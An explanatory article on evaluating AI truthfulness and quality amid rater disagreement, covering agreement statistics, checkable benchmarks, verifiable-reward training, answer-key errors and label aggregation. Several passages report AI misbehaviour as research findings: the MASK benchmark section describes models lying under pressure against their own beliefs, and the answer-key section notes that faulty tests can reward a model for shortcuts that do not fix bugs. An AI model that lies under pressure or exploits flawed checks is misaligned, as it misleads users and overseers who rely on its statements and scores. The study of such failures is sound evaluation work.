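# How machine learning evaluates truthfulness and quality when people disagree

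## What is being judged, and why raters disagree

In machine learning, evaluation means measuring how well a system does a task. Evaluators usually use a test set, which is a fixed collection of items, such as questions or photographs, each paired with an answer they take to be right. They run the system on every item and report the share of its outputs that match those answers as its score. This works well for arithmetic but less well for much of what people now ask of language systems, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because competent people can read the same piece of advice carefully and still disagree on whether it is any good.

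The answers in a test set come from raters, people who label, score or compare items for training or evaluation (many papers call them "annotators" or "labellers"). An item's gold label is the single answer that evaluators treat as correct. When several raters judge the same item, the evaluators must reduce their answers to one.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long leftovers keep in the fridge, and it replies, "Three to four days. After that, smell them and decide." Five raters grade the reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5. A home cook likes how short it is and gives it a 5. A second rater, near the end of a long shift, misses the second sentence and also gives it a 5. A third gives it a 4 because the right figure may depend on whether the leftovers are rice or soup, which the question doesn't say. A fourth takes "helpful" to mean "complete", which the instructions neither confirm nor rule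 out, and gives it a 2. The fifth, a restaurant inspector, gives it a 1 because she knows that food can carry dangerous bacteria without smelling bad.

The most common grade is 5, the middle grade is 4, and the average is 3.4, which rounds to 3, a grade that no rater gave. Evaluators could defend any of these as the gold label. They could also keep the label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each grade. Here that is 40% for 5 and 20% each for 4, 2 and 1.

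*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of chatbot responses in which three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The first public version had only about 10,000 pairs because the dataset's makers had removed the items on which raters disagreed most.

That kind of tidying is common. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) describe how designers write instructions to get the highest agreement they can, then settle the remaining conflicts by hand or by a statistical rule. Basile and colleagues call the resulting gold labels an idealisation, because many items have more than one correct answer and raters differ even over items that have only one. They point to disagreement in tasks that look objective, such as deciding whether a word in a tweet is a noun or a verb.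 Researchers in machine translation accepted long ago that a sentence has several good translations, and their metrics allow for more than one reference answer.

### Truthfulness, honesty and quality

Part of the trouble with the leftovers is that the five raters are not all judging the same thing. The standard definitions for two of the things they might be judging come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true. It is honest if whatever it states, it also believes. They add a third property, being undeluded, which links belief to the world. For every statement S:

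- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods. A system that never states or believes anything is also honest, truthful, and free of false beliefs, so evaluators also have to check that it answers questions.

Evans and colleagues prefer to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, mainly because outsiders can check it by comparing a statement with the world. To check honesty, outsiders must first establish what the system believes, and a developer could build a system so opaque that nobody can tell. Evans and colleagues also worry that if training rewards a system for a useful falsehood and punishes it for contradicting its beliefs, the easiest solution is for the system to acquire the false belief.

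Truthfulness is hard to judge because nobody has a full list of what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore propose to penalise only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. But somebody has to decide what likelihood of falsehood is unacceptable, and reasonable people may well disagree.

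Honesty is harder to measure, but it can be measured. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 examples, each pairing a verifiable fact with a prompt that gives the system a reason to misstate it, for instance in a press statement. They also asked each system about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If its answers were consistent, they called that answer its "belief", and the word means no more than that here. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the system's belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, but the result is still good evidence that a test of factual knowledge does not also measure honesty. The benchmark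 deliberately excludes topics on which the truth is subjective or widely debated, so the method would need further work to cover them.

Quality covers the rest: whether a response is useful and clear, and whether it shows good judgement about what to include. The line between quality and truthfulness is blurry. Evans and colleagues describe a "broad" truthfulness that includes being informative and not misleading people with true statements, but set it aside as too vague to enforce. In the leftovers example, "three to four days" is a claim that can be false, while "Smell them and decide" is an instruction, which can be bad advice but not false. The kitchen inspector's objection to that instruction therefore concerns quality, even though it rests on a fact about bacteria.

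### Three sources of disagreement

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, trace disagreement to the item, the task and the rater. (Basile and colleagues had an earlier list without the task, because they assumed a well-designed one.)

Raters disagree when an item is ambiguous or lacks context. One prompt in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduced itself in prose as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed the program's command prompt and waited for input. Zhang and colleagues point out that both are valid readings of the request, and a rater who prefers one has made no mistake. Asking the user which they meant would settle the question, but raters usually cannot.

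Raters disagree when the task's instructions are vague or its options do not fit what they think. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines the case of a rater who must answer Yes or No and finds both reasonable. Two raters with the same view of an item may then give opposite answers, so the data will show a disagreement that does not exist. The remedy is to let raters tick every option they find reasonable, or to add a "Maybe" and tell them when to use it. Xu and Jurgens report that ratings vary more on fine-grained scales than on two-way ones, and that item order and rater fatigue also affect the answers.

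Differences between raters are the most varied source of disagreement. Some raters make mistakes, like missing the sentence in the leftovers example. Others lack expertise. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, untrained raters did no better than chance at telling human writing from text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Raters also differ in taste and values. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and raters disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Background affects some tasks more consistently than others. Raters' political and racial attitudes correlate with what they label toxic, including how they treat African American English, but demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. In any case, a rater's group is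 a poor guide to how that person will answer.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides these sources of disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and clerical errors, and better procedures can reduce it. Signal is disagreement that arises because raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience, and researchers should record and study it. The distinction is useful, but the kitchen inspector does not fit it neatly. Her grade differs because she knows something the others do not, rather than because of a mistake or a personal outlook. A majority vote would discard her grade, the best informed of the five, and Xu and Jurgens give the outnumbered expert as one of the standard objections to majority voting.

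### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters who use one label most of the time will often coincide by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

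Suppose two raters mark 100 answers "good" or "bad" and agree on 80 of them. If each says "good" 90 times, they would both say "good" by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both say "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.82. If each says "good" 50 times, p_e is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

| Each rater says "good" | Both "good" | Both "bad" | Split | p_o | p_e | κ |
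|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 times | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| 50 times | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The value is negative even though the raters agree four times in five, because each marked ten answers as bad and they never picked the same one. Anyone who wanted these raters to catch bad answers would learn nothing from their 80% agreement. But kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is, so a low value can partly reflect a test set in which nearly everything is good. This makes it risky to compare kappas across different test sets. The published bands that call one range "moderate" and the next "substantial" are conventions with little justification.

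Kappa in its basic form needs two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and lets the analyst choose how much each disagreement counts. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. For example, if three raters give one response 5, 5 and 4 and another 1, 2 and 2, alpha is only 0.23 when all differences in grade count equally. It is 0.89 when the penalty is the square of the distance between the grades, which better matches the impression that these raters largely agree.

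Zhang and colleagues report a version of kappa with the same squared penalty. It is 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 response pairs with four raters each. Both figures are low for the kind of data developers use to train and test chatbots. Raters' mistakes and differences in their values lower the coefficient in the same way, so how much of the disagreement is error has to be measured separately.

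### Agreement as a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement among raters as a limit on how well any system can score. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* studies programs that label tweets as positive, neutral or negative. Its main hypothesis is that agreement between raters approximates an upper bound on a program's performance. The intuition is that if people match each other on only 70% of items, a program that matches them on 90% must be doing something other than the task.

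A system can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that on each of a set of yes-or-no questions, 80% of raters favour one answer and 20% the other. Two raters picked at random agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time, but a system that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. If the gold label is the majority vote of five raters, the system matches it about 94% of the time. The calculation holds whether the 20% are mistaken or see things differently. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reached the same conclusion using a large set of simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They noted that the belief in this ceiling had persisted although earlier work had found real systems that exceeded it.

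A system can also pass the ceiling by learning the habits of particular raters. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports such a case with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which specialists classify as normal or abnormal. Published studies put agreement between specialists at 82 to 88 percent, but this did not limit the models on one widely used dataset, because a single team had labelled it and a model could learn to reproduce that team's judgement.

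A system that agrees with human raters more often than they agree with each other does not necessarily have superhuman skill. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) tests how well systems assess scientific figures. In that test, pairs of human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while an automated grader came within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an average varies less than one person's rating.

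A fairer ceiling scores people and systems against the same target. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates it from how well individual raters match the pooled ratings, but warns that a model may still exceed the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's raters into two groups, one to set the ceiling and the other to score the system. If a system beats this ceiling by more than the margin of error, that triggers a check for leaked test answers, mismatched procedures or a ceiling set too low.

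### Ways of responding to disagreement

Researchers and developers have responded to disagreement in several ways. Many use only questions that a fixed procedure, such as an answer key or a proof checker, can mark right or wrong. Others treat disagreement as error and use statistics to estimate the right answer from many raters' answers. A growing group keeps the disagreement, and trains or tests systems on the distribution of labels or on each rater's own answers. Chatbot developers often ask users which of two responses they prefer and count the results. Some split the judgement into parts, such as single factual claims or the lines of a written rubric, hoping that people will agree more readily on the parts than on the whole. On politically divisive subjects, some look for responses that people on opposing sides approve of at similarly high rates.

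## The case for questions with checkable answers

Much of machine learning research uses only questions that an answer key, software tests or a proof-checking program can mark. This practice took hold in the 1980s, when American AI researchers needed a way to show their funders that their systems were improving.

### The Common Task Framework

In the 1960s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars and asked for little accounting in return. Researchers made ambitious promises. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. When researchers largely failed to keep such promises, funding fell sharply. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024)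 describes the downturn of the 1970s as a crisis of both trust and funding. It quotes John Pierce, a vice-president of Bell Labs, who thought AI researchers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted funding on stricter terms, now known as the Common Task Framework. DARPA precisely defined a task and a numerical measure of success, such as the share of spoken words a system transcribes correctly. Every team received the same training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no competing system, held back a test set and scored every team on it in the same way. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of datasets, one of the first to be produced was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people each reading ten sentences aloud. A prototype came out on CD-ROM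 in December 1988.

Each part of the arrangement helps prevent people from fooling themselves or others. Kenneth Church, a researcher in the field, called the resulting programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A test from the 1960s shows why the data must be shared. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and tried other laboratories' published methods on them. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy was only 19.6% accurate on this data. The test set is hidden because a system can memorise answers it has already seen. A fixed scoring rule lets a funder who knows nothing about speech recognition see whether this year's system beats last year's.

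At first, researchers objected to taking a test twice a year, and some compared it to being back in first grade. But once they had a scoring program, they could run it themselves on data they had set aside, and soon they were doing so every hour. Some laboratories joined in without any DARPA money. The method appealed to researchers because they could make a small change to a system, score it, keep the change if the score went up, and quickly try something else.

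Human judgement is too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues had twelve academics and students read 41 papers and record how each had collected its human labels. The work cost about €6,300 in staff time, and the readers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.585.

The statistics behind a test score are simple. Freiesleben and Zezulka write it as an average error:

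R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is one of the n test items, yᵢ is its gold label, and ℓ is the penalty, for instance 0 if the answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. The score is a good estimate of how the system would do on new items if the system was built without access to the test items, the test items were drawn independently from the same population as the new ones, and there are enough of them. If a system gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 8 points for 100 questions.

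These conditions concern sampling, and the formula takes the labels as given. Many automatic scores, however, depend indirectly on human judgement. ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, got its labels from about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries. A program can use those labels to score a new system in minutes without asking anyone, but it treats any mistake or majority opinion in them as the correct answer.

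### A bet on human labels

Some researchers expected machine learning to stop relying on human raters. *Will Machine Learning Outgrow Human Labeling?* (Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal bet on this. Mike Schaekermann and Christopher Homan predicted that a smaller share of machine learning papers would use human-labelled data for training or evaluation in 2025 than in 2020. Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh of Google Research bet against them.

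Schaekermann and Homan expected researchers who wanted trustworthy numbers to turn to facts that anyone can look up later, such as whether a patient fell ill. One reason was that raters are unreliable. Doctors often disagree about what a medical image shows, and getting dependable labels from them takes expensive procedures. Schaekermann and Homan accepted that facts of this kind might sometimes represent human judgement less well. They also thought that people who enjoy the mathematics of learning algorithms often have no patience for the "messy and awkward work" of collecting labels, and would use automatically gathered data because it is less trouble. Wearable sensors would supply more of this data. Many valuable problems, such as forecasting the weather, also need no human opinion.

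Aroyo and Paritosh answered that automatically gathered data was already plentiful and had not replaced human labels. Search engines record vast numbers of clicks, yet the demand for human labels in search kept growing. They expected it to grow further because people increasingly want systems to detect subjective things like toxicity and fake news, which no sensor records. They saw disagreement between raters on such matters as a nuance that AI systems were missing. They added that finding the biases in data such as past hiring decisions also requires human labels.

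The two sides agreed on a test. Each year they would draw 60 papers at random from each of three conferences (AAAI, NeurIPS and The Web Conference). One bettor from each side would read each paper and say whether it used human-labelled data. If they disagreed they would discuss it, with two referees to decide, and would throw the paper out if nobody could reach a consensus. They would then compare the share in 2020, p₁, with the share in 2025, p₂:

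z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p̄ is the share in both years combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers. Schaekermann and Homan would win if z exceeded 1.645, the 5% threshold for a one-sided test, and Aroyo and Paritosh would win otherwise.

That was a demanding target. Suppose 126 of the 180 papers, or 70%, used human labels in 2020. This is plausible, since *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) judged that 103 of 141 papers applying machine learning, or 73%, used human labels. Schaekermann and Homan would win only if the number dropped to 111 or fewer, so even if the true share fell by eight percentage points, they would have only about an even chance. The question is also broad, since a paper that tests a new method on ImageNet counts as using human labels even if its authors hired no raters.

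The bettors do not appear to have published a result, and the bet's web page listed none in August 2026. The nearest evidence comes from language research and covers something narrower, the share of papers in which people judged a system's output. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, used language models to sort more than 9,000 papers from a similar group of conferences. By their count, people judged the output in 61% of the papers on long-form text in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

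Both sides could find some support in this. The share fell, but the number of such papers in Mei and colleagues' counts nearly doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, because so many more researchers were working on long texts. The use of language models to grade other models' output grew fastest, and neither side's published reasons had included it. In Yang and colleagues' sample, it rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that the share of dataset papers introducing model-generated data also rose between 2022 and 2024 at every conference it covered. Schaekermann and Homan were right that researchers would use a convenient automated substitute where they could get one, but the substitute was seldom an objective fact like a patient's later health.

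### Training on checkable answers

Checkable questions became more valuable when developers began to train language models on them as well as test with them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a fixed procedure instead of a person's opinion. One round of a common version goes like this:

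1. The developer picks a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics problem with a known solution.
2. The model writes several attempts at it, say eight. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A program takes the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code against a set of tests instead.
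4. The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's own reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
5. The training procedure changes the model's parameters so that attempts with positive numbers become more likely and the rest less likely.

The developer then repeats this over many thousands of questions. In symbols, the parameters θ move in the direction

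Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x)

where πθ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives attempt yᵢ on question x, rᵢ is that attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward. Developers usually add limits on how far the model can move in a single step.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that can solve a problem 1% of the time will get at least one of eight attempts right only about 8% of the time. One that can solve it half the time will nearly always produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Developers therefore need many questions that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve, and it helps a great deal that scoring costs almost nothing. The weakness is that the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning earns as much as a sound solution.

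The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, drew a general prediction from this kind of training. He starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Other tasks are the reverse: anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Work done in advance can make checking easier, and that is what an answer key or a set of tests amounts to. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He gives five conditions:

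- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Most tests fail the last condition because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples still gives a graded score. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a given size is a problem that meets all five conditions. Wei uses it to illustrate the kind of work done by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best.

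The word "law" overstates this claim. Wei gives no unit for measuring verifiability, so nobody can test whether the relationship is proportional. His main evidence is that most of the tests proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that tests failing the first four conditions have trouble becoming popular, which leaves few hard-to-check tests for comparison. AI could have the same record simply because researchers put most of their effort into convenient tests. It is still plausible that verifiability helps, because a training method that learns from thousands of scored attempts will get better results when scoring is quick and accurate.

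The first condition is the important one when people disagree. Wei calls it objective truth but defines it as agreement, and everyone may agree on something false. The difference hardly matters in arithmetic, because anyone who doubts an answer can work it out again. The advice about leftovers fails the condition whether it means truth or agreement. A program could meet the conditions on speed, scale and ranking by giving thousands of such replies a minute finely graded scores, but its makers would first have to choose between the home cook's idea of a helpful reply and the restaurant inspector's.

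### Errors in the answer key

Checkable questions, which their defenders often call objective, are marked objectively in the sense that the same answer gets the same mark every time. Their answer keys are less objective, as two recent corrections show.

Test questions can contain errors even in mathematics, where one would expect answer keys to be most reliable. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation. In June 2026 Epoch published a revision, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

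SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A system writes a repair for each fault, and a set of tests checks whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

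The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is enough to make comparisons between strong systems unreliable. If two systems both repair nearly everything correctly, their scores will differ mainly by how often each happens to write a repair that the faulty tests accept. The audit would also have missed most tests that wrongly accept bad repairs, because these would mostly be among the problems that models pass, and those were not in the sample.

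In training, accepting a wrong answer is usually worse than rejecting a right one. If the answer key for a mathematics problem contains an arbitrary wrong number, all eight attempts will probably fail to match it, and the model will learn nothing from that problem. This wastes computing time but does little other harm. If tests accept a shortcut that does not fix the bug, however, the model is rewarded for the shortcut and will use it more often.

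Defenders reply that people can find and correct such errors. Checkable questions leave a record of which items each system got wrong. When several strong systems fail the same item, a mathematician who works through the problem can usually settle who was right. The two corrections support this reply, and it is hard to imagine a similar list of corrections for five people's opinions of a chatbot's advice. But finding errors takes experts and time, and researchers go on publishing scores in the meantime. It is also harder to settle who was right in software than in mathematics. A test may reject a repair for lacking a detail that the description of the fault never mentioned, and whether the repair is correct then depends on how one reads the description. Raters disagree over ambiguous items for the same reason.

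The defenders have better evidence on another common complaint, that thousands of researchers using the same test set will eventually fit its peculiarities. *Datasets* describes an experiment in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and another image collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every system scored lower on the new sets, by about five years' worth of progress, but the systems that had done better on the old sets still tended to do better on the new ones. A score of 95% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs, even very similar ones, but the ranking of systems seems fairly reliable, at least for images.

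### What the method leaves out

Even when the answer key is correct, the answers may not be ones that anyone needed. Orr and Kang object that competition over scores leads researchers to neglect whatever is hard to quantify. Schaekermann and Homan had predicted something similar in their bet, that researchers would avoid problems that need human labels, though they didn't treat it as a scandal. People can also use a narrow test to measure a broad ability that it covers badly. They speak of the usual ImageNet competition as a test of image recognition, but of its 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of dog and three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). As Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, researchers need further assumptions, and evidence for them, to get from a score on those categories to a claim about recognising images in general.

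The Netflix Prize offers evidence both for and against relying on checkable questions. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%. Taste in films is subjective, but the company made it checkable by asking what rating a particular customer gave a particular film. Netflix had the ratings on file, so it could score predictions even when customers disagreed about a film. A team won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. By then the company had also moved into streaming and could see what people watched, so predicted ratings mattered less.

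Orr and Kang take this as a warning about optimising for a number. *Datasets* gives a more favourable account. The competition established the value of matrix factorisation, a method that predicts ratings from a few hidden traits of each customer and each film. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations as early as 1998, but few realised how much better it was than the usual methods until it was winning on the leaderboard. The winning system was of little use to Netflix, but researchers elsewhere could apply what they learned from the competition.

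This supports the defenders' more general reply that measured progress on a narrow question is worth more than unmeasured progress on a broad one. Minsky and Papert's students had a broad goal but no agreed way to measure their progress towards it. Speech researchers in the 1980s worked towards a narrow goal, and many now credit Wayne's programme with starting a long run of improvement in speech recognition.

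However, narrow measurements can mislead a field for years. On early tests of handwritten digits, neural networks did no better than support vector machines, a rival method, which is one reason interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s. Their advantage became clear only on larger tests such as ImageNet. Defenders of checkable questions can fairly reply that it took another checkable test to correct the mistake. But that defense depends on progress on the narrow question bringing progress on the broad one, and someone has to judge the broad one to find out whether it does, which for advice or writing means asking raters again.

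## Disagreement as error around one right answer

When evaluators go back to raters, they need a way to combine several answers into one. The most common approach assumes that every item has a single right answer and treats raters as imperfect instruments for finding it. Similarly, if five cheap thermometers in a room showed different temperatures, someone would use the readings to estimate the room's actual temperature.

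Treating disagreement as error around one right answer fits many labelling tasks well. A bone in an X-ray is either broken or not, so two radiologists who disagree about it cannot both be right. The evaluators then have to decide how many raters' answers to pay for and how to combine them.

### Votes, discussions and panels

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine raters' answers. If each rater independently gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time and the majority of five about 94%. Voting helps much less when raters are weaker. If five raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when raters are wrong more often than right, so five who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 32% of the time. Five labels per item also cost five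 times as much as one. The gain depends on raters making their errors independently, because five people who misread an instruction in the same way will agree on a wrong answer.

In another method, called adjudication, raters discuss the items they disagree on, and a senior person decides if they can't agree. This is good at catching lapses. The tired rater in the leftovers example would notice the missed sentence as soon as someone read it out. But discussion takes up several people's time. If raters dispute 200 of 1,000 items, and two raters and an adjudicator spend five minutes on each, that adds 50 hours of work. Discussion also gives up the independence that makes voting work, since a confident rater can talk a hesitant one out of a correct answer.

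Evaluators can also pay for better raters. Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the ImageNet test set, recommended costlier expert labels for test sets in general. But experts are scarce, and they disagree too, so a panel of radiologists usually needs a vote or a ruling to settle on a label. Treating one senior expert's labels as correct avoids this, but whenever the senior expert is wrong and a junior one is right, the junior's answer is counted as an error.

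### Estimating each rater's errors

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to give reliable raters more weight even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene were concerned with errors in patients' records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes their data, in which a small group of anaesthetists, working from a standard form, graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart.

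The model assumes that each patient has a true grade, which nobody observes. Each rater has an error table that gives, for every true grade, the probability that the rater will answer 1, 2, 3 or 4. The table holds more information than a single accuracy figure. For example, if a strict fact-checker accepts only half of all true statements but almost never accepts a false one, a "true" from them is strong evidence that a statement is true, while a "false" is weak evidence that it is false.

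If the evaluators knew the error tables, they could work out the probability of each label with Bayes' theorem:

P(zᵢ = k | ratings) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Here zᵢ is the true label of item i, and πₖ is the share of all items whose true label is k. Rater j gave item i the answer yᵢⱼ, and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability of that answer in rater j's table when the true label is k. The symbol Πⱼ multiplies these probabilities across raters.

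For example, suppose three raters judge a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. A rater who is right 90% of the time says "true", and two who are right 60% of the time say "false". The "true" answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. For each "false" answer, that ratio is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The odds are therefore 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1 that the statement is true, although the majority says it is false. Six of the weaker raters would have to say "false" to outweigh the stronger one.

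In practice the evaluators know neither the labels nor the tables, so they estimate each from the other:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each item.
2. Fill in each rater's error table by counting how often the rater gave each answer to items with each provisional label.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of every label for every item.
4. Recount the tables, using those probabilities as fractional counts, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

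It may seem impossible to learn how accurate people are without an answer key, but the pattern of agreement between them contains the information. On balanced yes-or-no questions, if two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ err independently and agree on a share a of the items, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The 90% rater in the example agrees with each 60% rater on 58% of items, and the 60% raters agree with each other on 52%. That gives three equations for three unknown accuracies, and solving them recovers 90%, 60% and 60%. With only two raters, there is one equation for two unknowns. The biostatistician Walter made the same point about medical diagnosis, that three independent fallible observers are enough to estimate error rates but two are not.

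The equations have a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 40% and 40%, so we cannot use agreement alone to distinguish good raters from bad ones who are wrong in a consistent way. Starting from the majority vote steers the calculation towards the solution in which raters are mostly right, but this assumes that they are.

In a small dataset, a rater may happen never to confuse two particular grades. The estimated probability of that mistake is then zero, so a single answer from that rater can rule out a label regardless of how everyone else answered. Pullin and colleagues reduce this effect by starting each rater's table roughly as if the rater had already judged eight items of each true grade and got 60% of them right.

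*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's method with majority vote in a simulation of 1,500 yes-or-no items and 12 raters: five experts, five mediocre raters and two who were wrong at least half the time. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often. Without the two bad raters, the advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The simulated raters made errors independently, exactly as the method assumes, so the gain with real people could well be smaller.

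Majority vote can even be more accurate than Dawid and Skene's method. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the two in two situations. When a few experts work among many careless raters, Dawid and Skene's method identifies the experts and is more accurate. When raters are expert on only one type of item, it relies too heavily on these specialists and mislabels items of the other type.

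### One label on each of many items

These methods all collect several labels for each item. If the aim is only to find out which of two systems is better, it is usually better to label more items once each. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) considers evaluators who have a fixed number of labels for comparing two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. The evaluators pick the classifier that matches the labels more often. If they collect m labels for each item and take the majority, they can cover only 1/m as many items. Dorner and Hardt prove that when the total number of labels is large enough, the chance of picking the better classifier is highest at m = 1.

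Wrong labels usually lower both systems' scores, so they shrink the gap between them without reversing it. If the better system's true lead is ε and each label is right with probability q, its expected lead on the test is (2q − 1)ε. With labels that are right 80% of the time, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 3. Taking the majority of three labels per item raises the expected lead to about 4 points, or 1.32 times as large. But for the same total number of labels, the test then has a third as many items, which makes the random error √3, or about 1.73, times as large. A majority of three labels never multiplies the expected lead by more than 1.5, so it cannot offset the larger random error.

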